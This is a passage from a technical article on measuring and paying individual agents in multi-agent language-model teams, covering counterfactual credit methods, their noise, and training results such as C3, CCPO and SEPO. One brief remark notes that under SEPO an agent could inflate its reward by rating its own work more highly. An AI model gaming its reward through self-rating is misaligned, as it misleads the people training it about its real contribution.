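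Lu and colleagues tested this comparison by replacing the model behind each GPT-5.4 agent with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from the same developer, while keeping the agent's role, prompt and tools. Removing the orchestrator had lowered the success rate by 0.16 to 0.34, more than removing any other agent in the same team. Replacing its model changed the success rate by between −0.04 and +0.03. The teams needed an orchestrator, but the open model did the job about as well as GPT-5.4. An operator who based pay on the effect of removing each agent would therefore have paid the orchestrator the most, while one who based pay on the effect of replacing its model would have paid it almost nothing.

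Most other agents were replaceable too. The median effect of a replacement was 0.012, compared with 0.026 for a removal, and 46% of replacements raised the success rate, roughly what chance would produce if most of them made no real difference. But replacing the Coder's model lowered success in every arrangement, so part of the Coder's value came from its model and not just from its exclusive tool.

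A substitute can look better than it is when judged by success rate alone. On the office tasks, replacing the one to three agents whose replacement looked most promising raised success by 1.5 to 6.5 percentage points, but it also raised the teams' token use by 19% to 73%. An operator would want to subtract the cost of the tokens from the joint outcome.

The choice of substitute matters as well. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues started with teams of Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite agents on the Minecraft tasks and tried five smaller open models as replacements. With three agents replaced, Llama-3.1-8B kept the team near its original success rate, while three Qwen3 models left it 5 to 6 points lower. The largest Qwen3 model did about as well as the smallest, despite having four times as many parameters, so a substitute's size was a poor guide to how high a standard it would set. Llama-3.2-3B produced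 practically no useful actions, so comparing an agent with it was much like comparing the agent with nothing. A substitute identical to the agent would reduce the agent's average difference reward to zero, just as using the agent's own average as the default does.

Removing an agent and replacing it can give opposite answers about whether it helps. Lu and colleagues tested MDTeamGPT, a team of simulated doctors and reviewers, on 200 medical ethics questions. Replacing the models behind three of its agents raised the score by 4 percentage points, whereas removing three agents lowered it by 4.6. These are changes of only eight or nine answers, so their sizes are uncertain. The results can conflict because an agent can do a necessary job badly, so that the team does worse without the agent but better with another model in its place.

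Lu and colleagues conclude that each procedure defines a different "game", the economists' term for a rule that assigns a value to every possible group of agents. An agent therefore has no single contribution that they all measure, and the operator has to choose the default that suits the decision at hand. In one experiment, Lu and colleagues wanted to pick the one agent in each team that would benefit most from a better prompt. Picking by the effect of removing an agent gave an average success rate of 44.2%. Picking by the measured effect of the new prompt gave 48.0%, because the agents a team can't do without are not always the ones with the most room to improve.

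When the reward is a payment, the operator is deciding whether to hire the agent, so the default should be whatever the operator would otherwise use, which may be a cheaper model, a template or nothing. But the operator pays less if it names a stronger default than the one it would really have used, and the agent's owner usually can't check. Before agreeing to run the agent, an owner would therefore want the operator to name the default and make its outputs available for inspection.

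## Estimating the outcome that did not happen

The operator can observe the joint outcome with the agent at work. To calculate the difference reward, the operator also needs the outcome that would have occurred under the chosen default. There are four ways to obtain it.

| Method | What it requires | Cost | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate it from a formula | A known formula for G | Almost nothing | A wrong formula |
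| Re-run the system | A way to return to an earlier point | Many partial runs for each agent | Chance, and anything the operator failed to restore |
| Predict it with a trained model | Many past runs to learn from | Training, then almost nothing | Prediction errors larger than the contribution |
| Ask a language model to judge it | A record of the run | A few model calls | Systematic misjudgement |

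### Calculating it from a formula

*Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (Malialis, Devlin and Kudenko, 2016) studies agents that compete for resources such as traffic lanes. G is the sum of the lanes' values, and each lane's value depends only on how many cars use it. To find the outcome without one car, the operator lowers the count in that car's lane by one and recalculates G.

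In one test problem, tourists choose between sections of a beach. A section with room for 6 is worth x·e^(−x/6) when it has x visitors, which is 2.173 for five visitors, 2.207 for six and 2.180 for seven. With six visitors, each has a difference reward of 2.207 − 2.173 = 0.034. If a seventh arrives, everyone's reward in that section becomes −0.027, because the section would be worth more with one fewer visitor.

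This method is free of noise, but it assumes that the other tourists would have stayed where they were. It also fails when the learning agents are not the ones competing for the resource, for example when they control traffic lights instead of cars. Malialis and colleagues note that the operator then has to estimate the counterfactual outcome.

The software example also relied on a formula, since its table gave the value of every possible team. Real clients have no such table, and nobody has a formula for calculating the value of a language-model team's output from the team's messages.

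### Re-running the team from a recorded point

An operator without a formula can go back and try something else. C3, short for "credit assignment by counterfactual continuation", is the method that Chen and colleagues propose in place of deleting an agent's message. It has four steps:

1. Run the team normally, and record every message along with what its author had read.
2. Choose one message, and have the same agent write several alternatives from the same context.
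3. Return the team to that point, insert one alternative and let the agents downstream finish the job. Do this several times for each alternative, and average the outcomes.
4. From each alternative's average, subtract the mean of the other alternatives' averages.

Suppose a planner writes four alternative plans, and the team tries each one four times, succeeding 4, 3, 1 and 0 times. Each plan's credit is its success rate minus the average success rate of the other three. The first plan's credit is 1 − (0.75 + 0.25 + 0)/3 = 0.67, and the last plan's is −0.67. Leaving a plan out of its own comparison prevents a good plan from raising the average it is compared with.

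C3 compares an agent with its own usual behaviour, so the credits average zero and would not work as a wage. To pay the planner, an operator could use the same procedure but insert the default, such as a plan written by a cheaper model, in the third step.

Chen and colleagues call the result exact when "the trace is the state", which means that the record contains everything that affects what happens next. Re-running from the record then gives the same distribution of outcomes as returning to the real moment would. The estimate still contains chance variation, but no systematic error. They sort systems into three cases:

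- **Recorded.** Tool results, memory contents and routing decisions all go into the record, and the operator restores them.
- **Resampled.** Some component is random, and the operator draws it afresh in each re-run. The estimate is still right on average, but noisier.
- **Hidden state.** Something that affects the rest of the run is neither in the record nor available to draw again, such as the contents of a live website. No guarantee applies.

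If an operator can't show that a system belongs to one of the first two cases, Chen and colleagues treat it as having hidden state.

The main drawback of re-runs is the amount of compute they need. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* reports that Kimi K2.6 can coordinate up to 300 subagents over 4,000 steps. Testing four alternatives four times each at every step would take 64,000 partial runs. If the average re-run started halfway through, that would use as much compute as 32,000 complete jobs. Testing one default per subagent, with 16 re-runs each, would take 4,800 partial runs. Removing only one agent at a time also saves compute. Lu and colleagues found that this used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens than methods that test many combinations of agents, and it often ranked the agents similarly.

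Reusing old logs would take much less computation. To estimate what would have happened if model B had taken over from model A halfway through, the operator could look up how B did on the same task alone. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) tested this on coding agents by rebuilding the software environment partway through a task and letting a different model continue. The swap changed between 61% and 94% of the later actions. In five cases either the log or the real continuation showed a success, and the log was wrong in all five. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of them. Five cases is very few, and the small models in this test rarely solved anything. But the problem is general, because the second model starts from half-finished work that it never saw when working alone.

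### How noisy the re-runs are

Chen and colleagues tested C3 on a two-agent team in which a Reasoner plans the solution to a mathematics problem and an Actor carries it out. To get a reference ranking of four alternative plans, they ran 16 fresh continuations of each. They then used rank correlation to measure how well other estimates reproduced that ranking. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

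With four continuations per plan, C3's estimates agreed with a reference set of 16 continuations at 0.69. A second set of 16 agreed with the reference at only 0.73, so C3's score was close to the highest this reference could measure. A critic trained on C3's own data to predict each plan's success scored 0.29, and training it on two or four times as much data did not close the gap.

A good ranking can coexist with a lot of noise in each credit. For n alternatives with c re-runs each, the variance that chance adds to one credit is

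σ²n / (c(n − 1))

where σ² is the variance of the outcome between re-runs of the same alternative. For a pass-or-fail task that succeeds half the time, σ² is 0.25. With four alternatives and four re-runs of each, the variance is 0.083 and the standard deviation is 0.29. A plan that truly deserved a credit of 0.3 would therefore be only about one standard deviation from zero. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many re-runs.

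The number of agents does not appear in the formula, and the noise that Chen and colleagues observed was within 10% of the predicted variance for teams with between two and ten decision points. But the differences between alternatives can be much smaller in a longer chain. To measure this, they split the re-runs into two halves, ranked the alternatives using each half, and correlated the two rankings. The result is called split-half reliability. They measured it for the opening message of each workflow:

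| Workflow | Variance of the alternatives' true values | Variance of a four-run average due to chance | Split-half reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent chain | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.64 |
| Two agents alternating, four turns | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.46 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.28 |
| Three-agent chain | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.16 |
| Five-agent chain | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.15 |
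| Ten-agent chain | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.01 |

The first agent in the ten-agent chain only restates the problem, and one restatement is about as good as another. Four re-runs can't show which of the agent's messages was best. Matching the two-agent chain's reliability would take roughly 100 re-runs of each alternative in each half, instead of two. This doesn't make the first agent worthless, since all of its messages might be equally useful.

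Single-agent tasks have the same problem. Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, estimated the credit for an agent's action at 172 moments in a text-based household game by comparing it with four alternatives, using 16 re-runs for each action. Zhang then repeated the process with new random seeds, bringing the total to 27,520 re-runs. The two sets of credits had an ordinary correlation of 0.74 but a rank correlation of only 0.33. This pattern would be expected if a few actions mattered a lot and most hardly mattered, because chance easily reorders credits near zero. Only three of the 172 credits were clearly different from zero.

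Restoring a run from saved text adds noise, because the server may group its calculations differently the second time, which changes the rounding errors. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured the effect on credit for single tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time. In the main test, restoring from text changed the sign of a credit, or moved it to or from zero, in 34% of cases. Repeating an identical procedure from the model's saved internal state did so in 15% of cases.

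The errors from restoring text averaged roughly zero, so over many jobs they would hardly affect payments proportional to credit. They would matter more for a bonus paid only when credit exceeds a threshold, because a small error can move an estimate across it. Matteson eliminated the differences by using software whose calculations do not depend on how the server groups requests.

### Predicting it with a trained model

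Once a developer has trained a critic, using it takes much less compute than re-runs. Developers usually check a critic by how well it predicts the team's total score, but *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) shows that a critic can predict that score well and still give badly wrong credit.

The FLARE benchmark simulates a fire that spreads randomly across a 64 × 64 grid. Four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight it for up to 100 steps. At each step, every agent chooses one of 20 combinations of a movement and a way of suppressing the fire. The simulator can save its state at any point, including that of its random number generator, and replay from there with a different action and the same random events.

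Using the same random events in both replays greatly reduces the noise in the credit. In a test under an earlier version of the rules, using different random events made the variance of the credit 934 times as large and made 47% of the credits negative, even though suppression never increases burning within a step.

For training, Moghaddasi replays one step without an agent's suppression. The agent's reward is the burning that its suppression prevented in that step, so a crew that only walks towards the fire earns nothing. But the training algorithm scores each action by both its immediate reward and later rewards. If a crew walks for five steps and prevents 3 units of burning on the sixth, the five moves also get credit for those 3 units. An owner who received the sum of the step rewards would have the same reason to send the crew.

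A one-step replay misses any delayed effect of the suppression. For example, a bulldozer that clears a strip of ground gets no credit if the strip stops a fire ten steps later.

Even so, teams trained with this reward did better than teams trained with the alternatives. Their average burn score, which measures how long each part of the map burned, was 20.9%, compared with 26.6% for a shared reward and 27.0% for credit from a critic similar to COMA's.

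Moghaddasi then tested four of the critics by replaying each of an agent's 20 possible actions to the end of the fire, using the same 16 sets of random events for each action. The critics explained more than 90% of the variation in the team's score, but the credit they gave was 9 to 16 times too large. At earlier moments, with 64 replays per action, the credit was 20 to 42 times too large, because the extra replays removed noise that had made the true credits look too large.

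A critic can predict the team's score well but estimate an action's credit badly, because credit is a small difference between two large predictions. If the team's score is around 100 and one action changes it by 0.5, a prediction that is off by 2 is very accurate for the score but useless for measuring the action's effect. The critics also ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, as they had before any training.

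Replay can also be inconclusive. For one critic, Moghaddasi ran 256 replays per action, and the results were still too noisy to establish which actions were better than others.

### Asking a language model to judge

The remaining method is to show a language model the record and ask what would have happened otherwise. In *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the agents do this themselves. Before acting, each agent considers whether its plan would help or harm the others, and asks for a payment if it would help or offers one if it would harm. After the task, it estimates its own marginal contribution and proposes a division of the reward, which the others can accept, reject or counter.

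In the simplest test, one agent can pay 1 to pull a lever that lets another collect 10. Together they gain 9, and alone neither gains anything, so the Shapley value gives each of them 4.5, and the second agent should pay the first 5.5. These amounts are easy to calculate because the rules specify every payoff. In most real work, an agent would have to guess what the team would have achieved without it.

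Hua and colleagues' general formula for this last stage doesn't quite compute a Shapley value, because it uses the agent's contribution to the full team every time instead of its contributions to different groups. Every term in the average is therefore the same, and the result is the difference reward with absence as the default. In the lever example, each agent would receive 9, and together the rewards would be twice what there is to share.

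Hua and colleagues' most realistic test used ChatDev, a simulated software company. They compared each role's reward with a weighted count of the code, decisions, documents and bug fixes it produced. On one of the two tasks, the chief technology officer and the programmer each received 25% of the reward, but based on the count, the officer should have received at most 12% and the programmer at least 31%. Most other roles' rewards were within or close to the ranges it implied. The count doesn't measure what the team would have lost without a role, however, and Hua and colleagues didn't run the company with a role missing.

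Lu and colleagues compared predicted outcomes with actual ones, using their Minecraft crafting teams. They asked language models to predict whether a team would succeed with certain agents removed, then ran the team without those agents. The predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, usually because the model predicted success and the team failed. GPT-5.4 was no more accurate than the smaller GPT-5-mini, and overestimated success by more. Standard ways of improving the models' predictions didn't consistently help.

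A judge that overestimates how well a team would do without an agent will underestimate what the agent adds. The judges had some ability to rank teams. In teams with an orchestrator and no direct contact between workers, the rank correlation between predicted and actual success was between 0.67 and 0.80, but the numerical predictions were less accurate than always guessing the overall average. When the workers could also talk to each other, the rank correlation fell to between −0.08 and 0.14. Judging used about a fifth as many tokens as removing the agents, which is a modest reduction given how unreliable the answers were.

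Scoring individual steps is no easier. A judge in Zhang's household game rated each action as harmful, neutral or helpful, and its ratings had a median rank correlation of 0.11 with the credit from re-runs. Newer models may do better at both tasks, but an operator should test them against real removals before assuming so.

### Work that nobody can replay

Re-running requires an environment that the operator can restore to its earlier state. Software in a sealed environment nearly meets this requirement. When Gonuguntla repeated 11,702 recorded commands in fresh copies of the environment, 99.99% finished with the same status code as before.

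People can't be reset this way. A customer can't unread a rude email, and another customer might have reacted differently. An operator could simulate the customer with a language model, but *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes evidence that simulated users are too cooperative and too alike, which makes agents look more competent than they are. If the simulated customers never get angry, an agent whose job is to calm angry customers will seem to add nothing.

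In a market, other traders respond to an agent's orders, and the recorded prices include the effects of those responses. Replaying the same prices without the agent's orders therefore doesn't show how prices would have moved. Live websites change by the hour, and re-running a task on one may have side effects, such as a second booking or a duplicate payment.

An operator can still run an experiment in which a random half of the customers get the team with the agent and the rest get the team with the default. This measures the agent's average contribution over many jobs but can't show what the agent added to any one of them.

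### When an estimate is good enough to pay on

An estimate can be good enough for training but not for payment. An error that is the same for all of an agent's actions does no harm in training, but in a payment it overpays or underpays the owner on every job and doesn't average out. An estimate used for payment therefore has to match the size of the contribution on average, and the estimates from the wildfire critics and the Minecraft judges did not. An operator who pays based on an estimate should compare it with real re-runs on a random sample of jobs.

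Chance is a separate problem. Suppose a team passes a client's tests 60% of the time with the default and 65% with the agent, so the agent adds 5 points. By the usual standard, a test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. The number of runs needed of each kind is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.40) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470

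or 2,940 in all. Detecting a contribution of 1 point would take about 25 times as many.

This number would be smaller if the operator could replay each run with the same random events. About 150 pairs of runs would then be enough if the agent rescued 5% of runs and spoiled none. Replaying runs this way is possible in a wildfire simulator but difficult with language models, because once two conversations diverge, the same random numbers no longer produce comparable words.

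The operator doesn't have to be sure what the agent added to every job, though. Suppose a pass is worth 100, so the agent adds 5 per job on average, and the operator bases each payment on 16 runs with the agent and 16 with the default. A single payment then has a standard deviation of about 17, and about a third of the payments are negative. The average payment would probably be between 4 and 6 over 1,000 jobs, but it could easily be zero or 10 over ten jobs.

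This averaging works only if the owner pays when the estimate is negative. If the operator rounds negative payments up to zero, the low estimates no longer offset the high ones. An agent that adds nothing would then earn about 7 per job, and the agent that adds 5 would earn nearly 10. The useful agent's advantage falls from 5 to less than 3, and the operator overpays both. Deducting negative estimates from later payments would fix this, but only for owners who keep working for the same operator.

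## Results from training teams with difference rewards

In simulations with many simple agents, teams trained with difference rewards often produce better joint outcomes than teams trained with a shared reward. In teams of two to four language models, the results are mixed, and in one study the shared reward did better on every measure. Errors in the rewards matter less in training than in payment, so if difference rewards are useful at all, they should improve the outcomes of teams trained with them.

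### Crowded bars and crowded pastures

One of the earliest tests used the El Farol bar problem, a puzzle from economics. Each night, every agent decides whether to visit a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't too crowded. If all the agents reason the same way, they all turn up or all stay at home. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, reported that agents designed with their theory performed nearly optimally. In a harder version, each agent picks one night of the week, and the joint outcome is everyone's total enjoyment, which falls if a night is too quiet or too busy. Wolpert and Tumer reported outcomes "orders of magnitude" better with difference rewards than with a shared reward, although the size of that gap depends heavily on how fast enjoyment falls as the bar fills up.

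Mannion, Devlin and colleagues (2017) ran a similar test in *Multi-Agent Credit Assignment in Stochastic Resource Management Games*, in which 100 shepherds share nine pastures in a 3 × 3 grid. Each shepherd stays put or moves to a neighbouring pasture. A pasture with x herds is worth x·e^(−x/4), which peaks at four herds, so 100 herds are far too many for nine pastures. The best possible total, 11.77, comes from putting four herds in each of eight pastures and crowding the other 68 into the ninth.

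| What each agent received | Total value after training | Share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 9.68 | 82% |
| Shared reward | 7.23 | 61% |
| Nothing (random moves) | 6.95 | 59% |
| The value of its own pasture | 6.26 | 53% |

A shepherd who arrives fifth in a good pasture lowers its value from 1.472 to 1.433, and so earns a difference reward of −0.039. A shepherd who joins the ruined pasture earns almost 0, because it has almost no value left to lose. The surplus shepherds therefore do best by joining the ruined pasture, where they do the least harm. The same is true under a shared reward, but each agent then has to detect a change of 0.039 in a reward that 99 other agents are also changing, and the shared-reward agents ended up barely better than random.

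Difference rewards didn't produce the highest total, though. When Mannion and colleagues gave agents the shared reward plus a bonus for reaching the middle pasture, the total rose to 10.50. To design that bonus, someone had to know already that one pasture should be sacrificed.

The advantage nearly disappeared in an easier problem, where 20 agents each put up to six animals on one common pasture. When the agents chose only once, they reached 98.5% of the best possible value with the difference reward and 99.2% with the shared reward. When they chose 12 times in a row, they reached 99.0% with the difference reward and 98.3% with the shared reward. Agents with difference rewards learned faster in both versions.

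### Why only noise is at stake

Developers usually train language-model teams with policy gradients, where difference rewards and shared rewards push each agent in the same direction on average. This equal-gradient result holds as long as the subtracted amount, B_i, doesn't depend on the agent's own output. A difference reward can therefore help only by making the updates less noisy. Ben-Gal and Tong split that noise into three parts:

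noise = floor + E[w(B_i − B*)²] + E[w e²]

Here B* is the best amount to subtract, roughly the outcome one would predict from the other agents' outputs. The random error in the reward is e, and w is the squared length of the change in the agent's weights that would make its latest output more likely. No choice of B_i reduces the floor. A shared reward subtracts nothing, so its middle term is large whenever the other agents' outputs matter a lot. A difference reward usually brings B_i closer to B*, but estimating the counterfactual outcome can increase e, so the difference reward beats the shared reward only if it removes more noise than it adds.

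Quieter updates also allow faster training. For plain gradient ascent, a step of size η improves the team on average if

η < 2|∇J|² / (L · E|u|²)

where ∇J is the true slope of the team's expected outcome, L limits how quickly that slope can change, and u is the noisy update. Halving the average squared size of the updates therefore doubles the largest step that this formula guarantees to be safe. In eight small systems where Ben-Gal and Tong could calculate everything exactly, the quieter of two unbiased rewards led to faster learning in 36 of 40 comparisons.

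### Three agents and nine

Ben-Gal and Tong then trained teams of Llama-3.2-3B agents on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a router deploying one agent's answer.

Difference rewards produced no detectable benefit in a team of three agents. Over seven training runs, accuracy rose by 4.6 points with the shared reward and 3.4 points with an estimate of each agent's removal contribution, a gap well within chance. One difficulty was noise in the estimate. Because the grader scores only the deployed answer, the estimate has to divide each grade by the probability that the router would pick that answer, so a grade for an answer with a 1% probability counts a hundredfold. As the router became more confident, the estimate went from 1.9 times as noisy as the shared reward to 15.4 times, even though the exact contribution would have been less than half as noisy as the shared reward.

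A variant without that division had only 73% of the shared reward's noise, but it didn't help either. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points. With three agents, there may be too little noise for removing it to matter.

In the experiment with nine agents, the router picked an agent at random, so eight times out of nine an agent's shared reward was for another agent's answer. Before training, the removal estimate had 9% of the shared reward's noise for one of the roles, compared with 41% in a team of three. So that luck would affect both rewards equally, Ben-Gal and Tong placed identical copies of an agent in the same team and trained each copy on a different reward. The copy with the removal reward improved more than the copy with the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons (p = 7.5 × 10⁻⁵). At the highest of the three learning rates, 4 of 10 shared-reward copies finished more than 5 points below the untrained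 agent, and none of the removal copies did. With each reward at its own best learning rate, the removal reward's advantage was 5.5 points, but the interval was wide, from 0.1 to 20.

Ben-Gal and Tong committed to the design and predictions in advance, so this is good evidence that difference rewards can speed up learning in larger teams. But the setup favoured difference rewards, since the nine agents never interacted and nobody would deploy a router that ignores the answers. The removal reward also beat winner-take-all, which is unbiased under a random router, in 21 of 30 comparisons, but that could be chance (p = 0.071).

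### A Thinker and a Solver

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, trained pairs of AI agents in which a Thinker writes reasoning and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. For each training problem, they ran the pair four times and also had the Solver answer four times without the Thinker. Their method, CCPO, rewards the Thinker with the pair's score minus the score the Solver gets alone. Before some rescaling, the Thinker gets 1 if the pair is right and the Solver alone is wrong, 0 if both are right or both are wrong, and −1 if the pair is wrong and the Solver alone is right.

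The Solver has no leave-one-out reward because without a Solver there is no answer to score. The subtracted outcome would always be the same failure, so the Solver's difference reward would amount to the shared reward. Li and colleagues instead rewarded the Solver with a blend of the pair's score and the Solver's solo score. The weight on the pair's score is 1/(1 + e^(−m/s)), where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the Thinker's contributions so far. The two scores count equally if the Thinker has added nothing on average, and the pair's score counts for more if the Thinker has helped on average.

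The table shows accuracy on MATH500, which resembles the training problems, and on AMC23, a set of competition problems.

| Base model | MATH500, shared | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared | AMC23, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

When three other benchmarks are included, CCPO scored higher than the shared reward in 13 of 18 comparisons. With a different training algorithm and other models, it scored higher in 7 comparisons, lower in 5 and the same in 3. Most of these differences are small in absolute terms. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gain on MATH500 is 11 problems out of 500 and the loss on AMC23 is 5 out of 40. Li and colleagues trained each team only once, so either difference could be due to chance. They also note that they didn't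 match the two methods' computation, and CCPO used more because of the solver-only runs.

Another reason to expect little from CCPO's subtraction is that the main training algorithm, GRPO, already compares each attempt with the average for the same problem, which accounts for how hard the problem is. A solver-only run has nothing else in common with the pair's attempt, so subtracting its score removes no further noise and adds the random variation of another run. If the pair and the Solver alone each succeed half the time, the pair's score has a variance of 0.25 and the difference between the two scores has a variance of 0.5. Li and colleagues prove that their subtraction can reduce noise, but only compared with a shared reward from which the algorithm subtracts nothing. If CCPO's gains are real, they may come from another part of the method, such as the Solver's blended reward.

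The proof that both rewards have the same average gradient also holds only approximately here, because GRPO divides rewards by their spread. When Ben-Gal and Tong applied this step to their lower-noise variant, its noise rose from 73% of the shared reward's noise to 192%.

The trained Thinkers did contribute, since removing their messages lowered MATH500 accuracy by 1.4 to 4.6 points in the three pairs that Li and colleagues tested. But all three pairs had trained with CCPO, so we can't tell from this test whether Thinkers trained on a shared reward would have contributed less.

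Li and colleagues also tried SEPO, which needs no solver-only runs. Each agent rates its own work and its partner's on a fixed scale, and a formula turns the ratings into two shares that add up to 1. An agent's bonus, b, is its share minus its average share over several attempts at the same problem. Its reward is 1 + 0.2b when the answer is right and −1 − 0.2b when it is wrong. An agent with a share of 0.6 and an average of 0.5 would get 1.02 for a right answer and −1.02 for a wrong one.

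SEPO is thus very close to a shared reward, and it performed similarly, with 6 wins, 6 ties and 3 losses against the shared reward. The equal-gradient result doesn't apply to SEPO, because an agent's output includes its rating of itself, which affects its reward. In a team that is usually right, an agent could increase its reward by rating itself more highly.

### Comparing solutions to the same plan

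C3, which re-runs a team from a recorded point, produced a much larger gain. Chen and colleagues used it to train their Reasoner and Actor. For each problem, the Reasoner writes two plans and the Actor writes four solutions from each plan. Because the four solutions share a plan, comparing them removes the effect of the plan's quality. Each plan's score is the average over its four solutions, which also makes the Reasoner's reward less noisy. In CCPO, the solver-only runs don't share a plan with the attempts they are compared with.

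MAGRPO, the strongest rival method, makes eight separate runs per problem and gives both agents the same reward for each run. On MATH500, with messages limited to 512 tokens, C3 reached 82.8% and MAGRPO 74.5%, an average difference of 8.28 points over five training runs (95% interval 7.48 to 9.08). Extra computation can't explain the difference, because both methods scored eight final answers per problem, and C3 used 10 messages to produce them while MAGRPO used 16.

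The token limit may explain much of this. When Chen and colleagues raised it from 512 to 2,048 tokens, the untrained team scored 88.5%. Training with C3 raised the score to 89.5%, and MAGRPO reached 89.0% before its training broke down and the score fell to 1.9%. The untrained team with 2,048 tokens outscored every team trained under the 512-token limit, which suggests that much of what those teams learned was how to finish within that limit. C3 may have taught them that faster, but with 2,048 tokens it beat MAGRPO's best reported score by only half a percentage point.

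C3 also showed no clear advantage on the other three benchmarks in the 512-token test. Both methods already scored above 93% on two of them, and the third had only 30 problems.

### Reading chest X-rays

In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera (2026) compared the two rewards in a team of agents that writes reports on chest X-rays. Three agents describe the left, right and central regions, and a fourth combines their descriptions into the final report. All four start from MedGemma-4B, a medical model. The joint outcome is the sum of three scores for how well the final report matches a radiologist's, two for clinical content and one for wording.

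To compute the difference reward, the combining agent wrote a second report without one region's description, and that region's agent received the first report's score minus the second's. The combining agent itself received the shared reward throughout.

In the table below, the first four measures for each dataset compare wording, and the last three compare clinical content. Higher is better in every row.

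| Dataset | Measure | One agent, untrained | Team, untrained | One agent, trained | Team, difference reward | Team, shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | BLEU-1 | 0.333 | 0.252 | 0.465 | 0.575 | 0.598 |
| MIMIC-CXR | BLEU-4 | 0.052 | 0.044 | 0.116 | 0.136 | 0.142 |
| MIMIC-CXR | METEOR | 0.338 | 0.267 | 0.373 | 0.375 | 0.397 |
| MIMIC-CXR | ROUGE-L | 0.197 | 0.144 | 0.283 | 0.272 | 0.292 |
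| MIMIC-CXR | RadGraph F1 | 0.209 | 0.106 | 0.299 | 0.292 | 0.316 |
| MIMIC-CXR | CheXbert F1 | 0.523 | 0.309 | 0.502 | 0.518 | 0.556 |
| MIMIC-CXR | GREEN | 0.388 | 0.344 | 0.377 | 0.369 | 0.398 |
| IU X-ray | BLEU-1 | 0.244 | 0.210 | 0.598 | 0.561 | 0.591 |
| IU X-ray | BLEU-4 | 0.058 | 0.053 | 0.181 | 0.166 | 0.182 |
| IU X-ray | METEOR | 0.432 | 0.380 | 0.529 | 0.513 | 0.531 |
| IU X-ray | ROUGE-L | 0.212 | 0.163 | 0.339 | 0.323 | 0.348 |
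| IU X-ray | RadGraph F1 | 0.265 | 0.141 | 0.358 | 0.349 | 0.365 |
| IU X-ray | CheXbert F1 | 0.469 | 0.348 | 0.495 | 0.478 | 0.516 |
| IU X-ray | GREEN | 0.653 | 0.649 | 0.629 | 0.614 | 0.659 |

The shared reward beat the difference reward in all 14 rows. On IU X-ray, which the developers used only for testing, the team trained with difference rewards did worse than a single trained agent on every measure. The margins are modest, and the table gives only one score per method, so it doesn't show how much scores would vary between training runs. The rows also aren't independent, because they are scores for the same reports.

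Baba and colleagues attribute the result to the second report, which the combining agent writes from a prompt with an unfamiliar gap. The difference between the two scores therefore depends on both the value of the missing description and how well the agent handles the gap.

This explains well why the rewards measured contribution badly, but it doesn't fully explain why training suffered. The second report doesn't depend on what the removed agent wrote, so by the equal-gradient result, subtracting that report's score shouldn't push the agent in the wrong direction on average. The result is again approximate, because this team's training algorithm also divides rewards by their spread. The subtraction can add noise, though, because the second report's score also varies by chance. The less the second report resembles the first, the less shared noise the subtraction removes, and with only three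 regional agents, there was probably little shared noise to remove. Baba and colleagues conclude that for short, structured workflows like theirs, a shared reward is sufficient and preferable to a noisy difference reward.

### What training results leave open about payment

None of these experiments can show that a difference reward would work as a payment. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect training on average, so high accuracy after training isn't evidence that the rewards were the right size.

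CCPO's Qwen2.5-7B pair scored 77.6% on MATH500 with the Thinker's message and 76.0% without it. If a right answer were worth 100, the Thinker's difference payment would average 1.6 per problem. The experiment did not include costs, so it doesn't show whether that payment would cover the cost of running a second 7-billion-parameter model, which is a separate question from whether the reward trained that model well.

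The agents also could not decline to join, overstate their costs or save money by doing less. The developers owned every agent and chose what each one would learn from. Under those conditions, a shared reward produced the best radiology team, but if the four agents had different owners, an equal split would encourage free-riding.

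## Paying agents that have costs and private information

When agents have separate owners, each owner pays to run its agent and can turn down a job. The owner also usually knows more than the platform about what the agent costs to run and how much work it did.

Economists treat these gaps in knowledge as two problems. Under hidden information, the owner knows something before the job starts that the payer would need to choose well, such as the owner's costs. Under hidden action, the payer sees the result but not the effort behind it. For an AI agent, effort might mean using a larger model, reading more documents or checking an answer twice. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a marketing campaign. Providers of language models usually charge by the token or by subscription, so they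 earn the same whether or not the campaign works. A payment tied to the campaign's profit would give them a reason to make it work.

### Effort that nobody sees

Suppose two agents work on a project, and the owner of agent i chooses the agent's effort, e_i, at a cost of e_i²/2. The joint outcome is worth e_1 + e_2. Raising e_i adds value at a constant rate of 1 and adds cost at a rate of e_i, so the two rates are equal when e_i = 1.

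If the owners split the outcome equally, each receives half of what an extra unit of effort adds, so each chooses an effort of 1/2. A difference payment with zero effort as the default pays agent 1's owner (e_1 + e_2) − e_2 = e_1. The owner then receives the full value of any extra effort, so it chooses an effort of 1.

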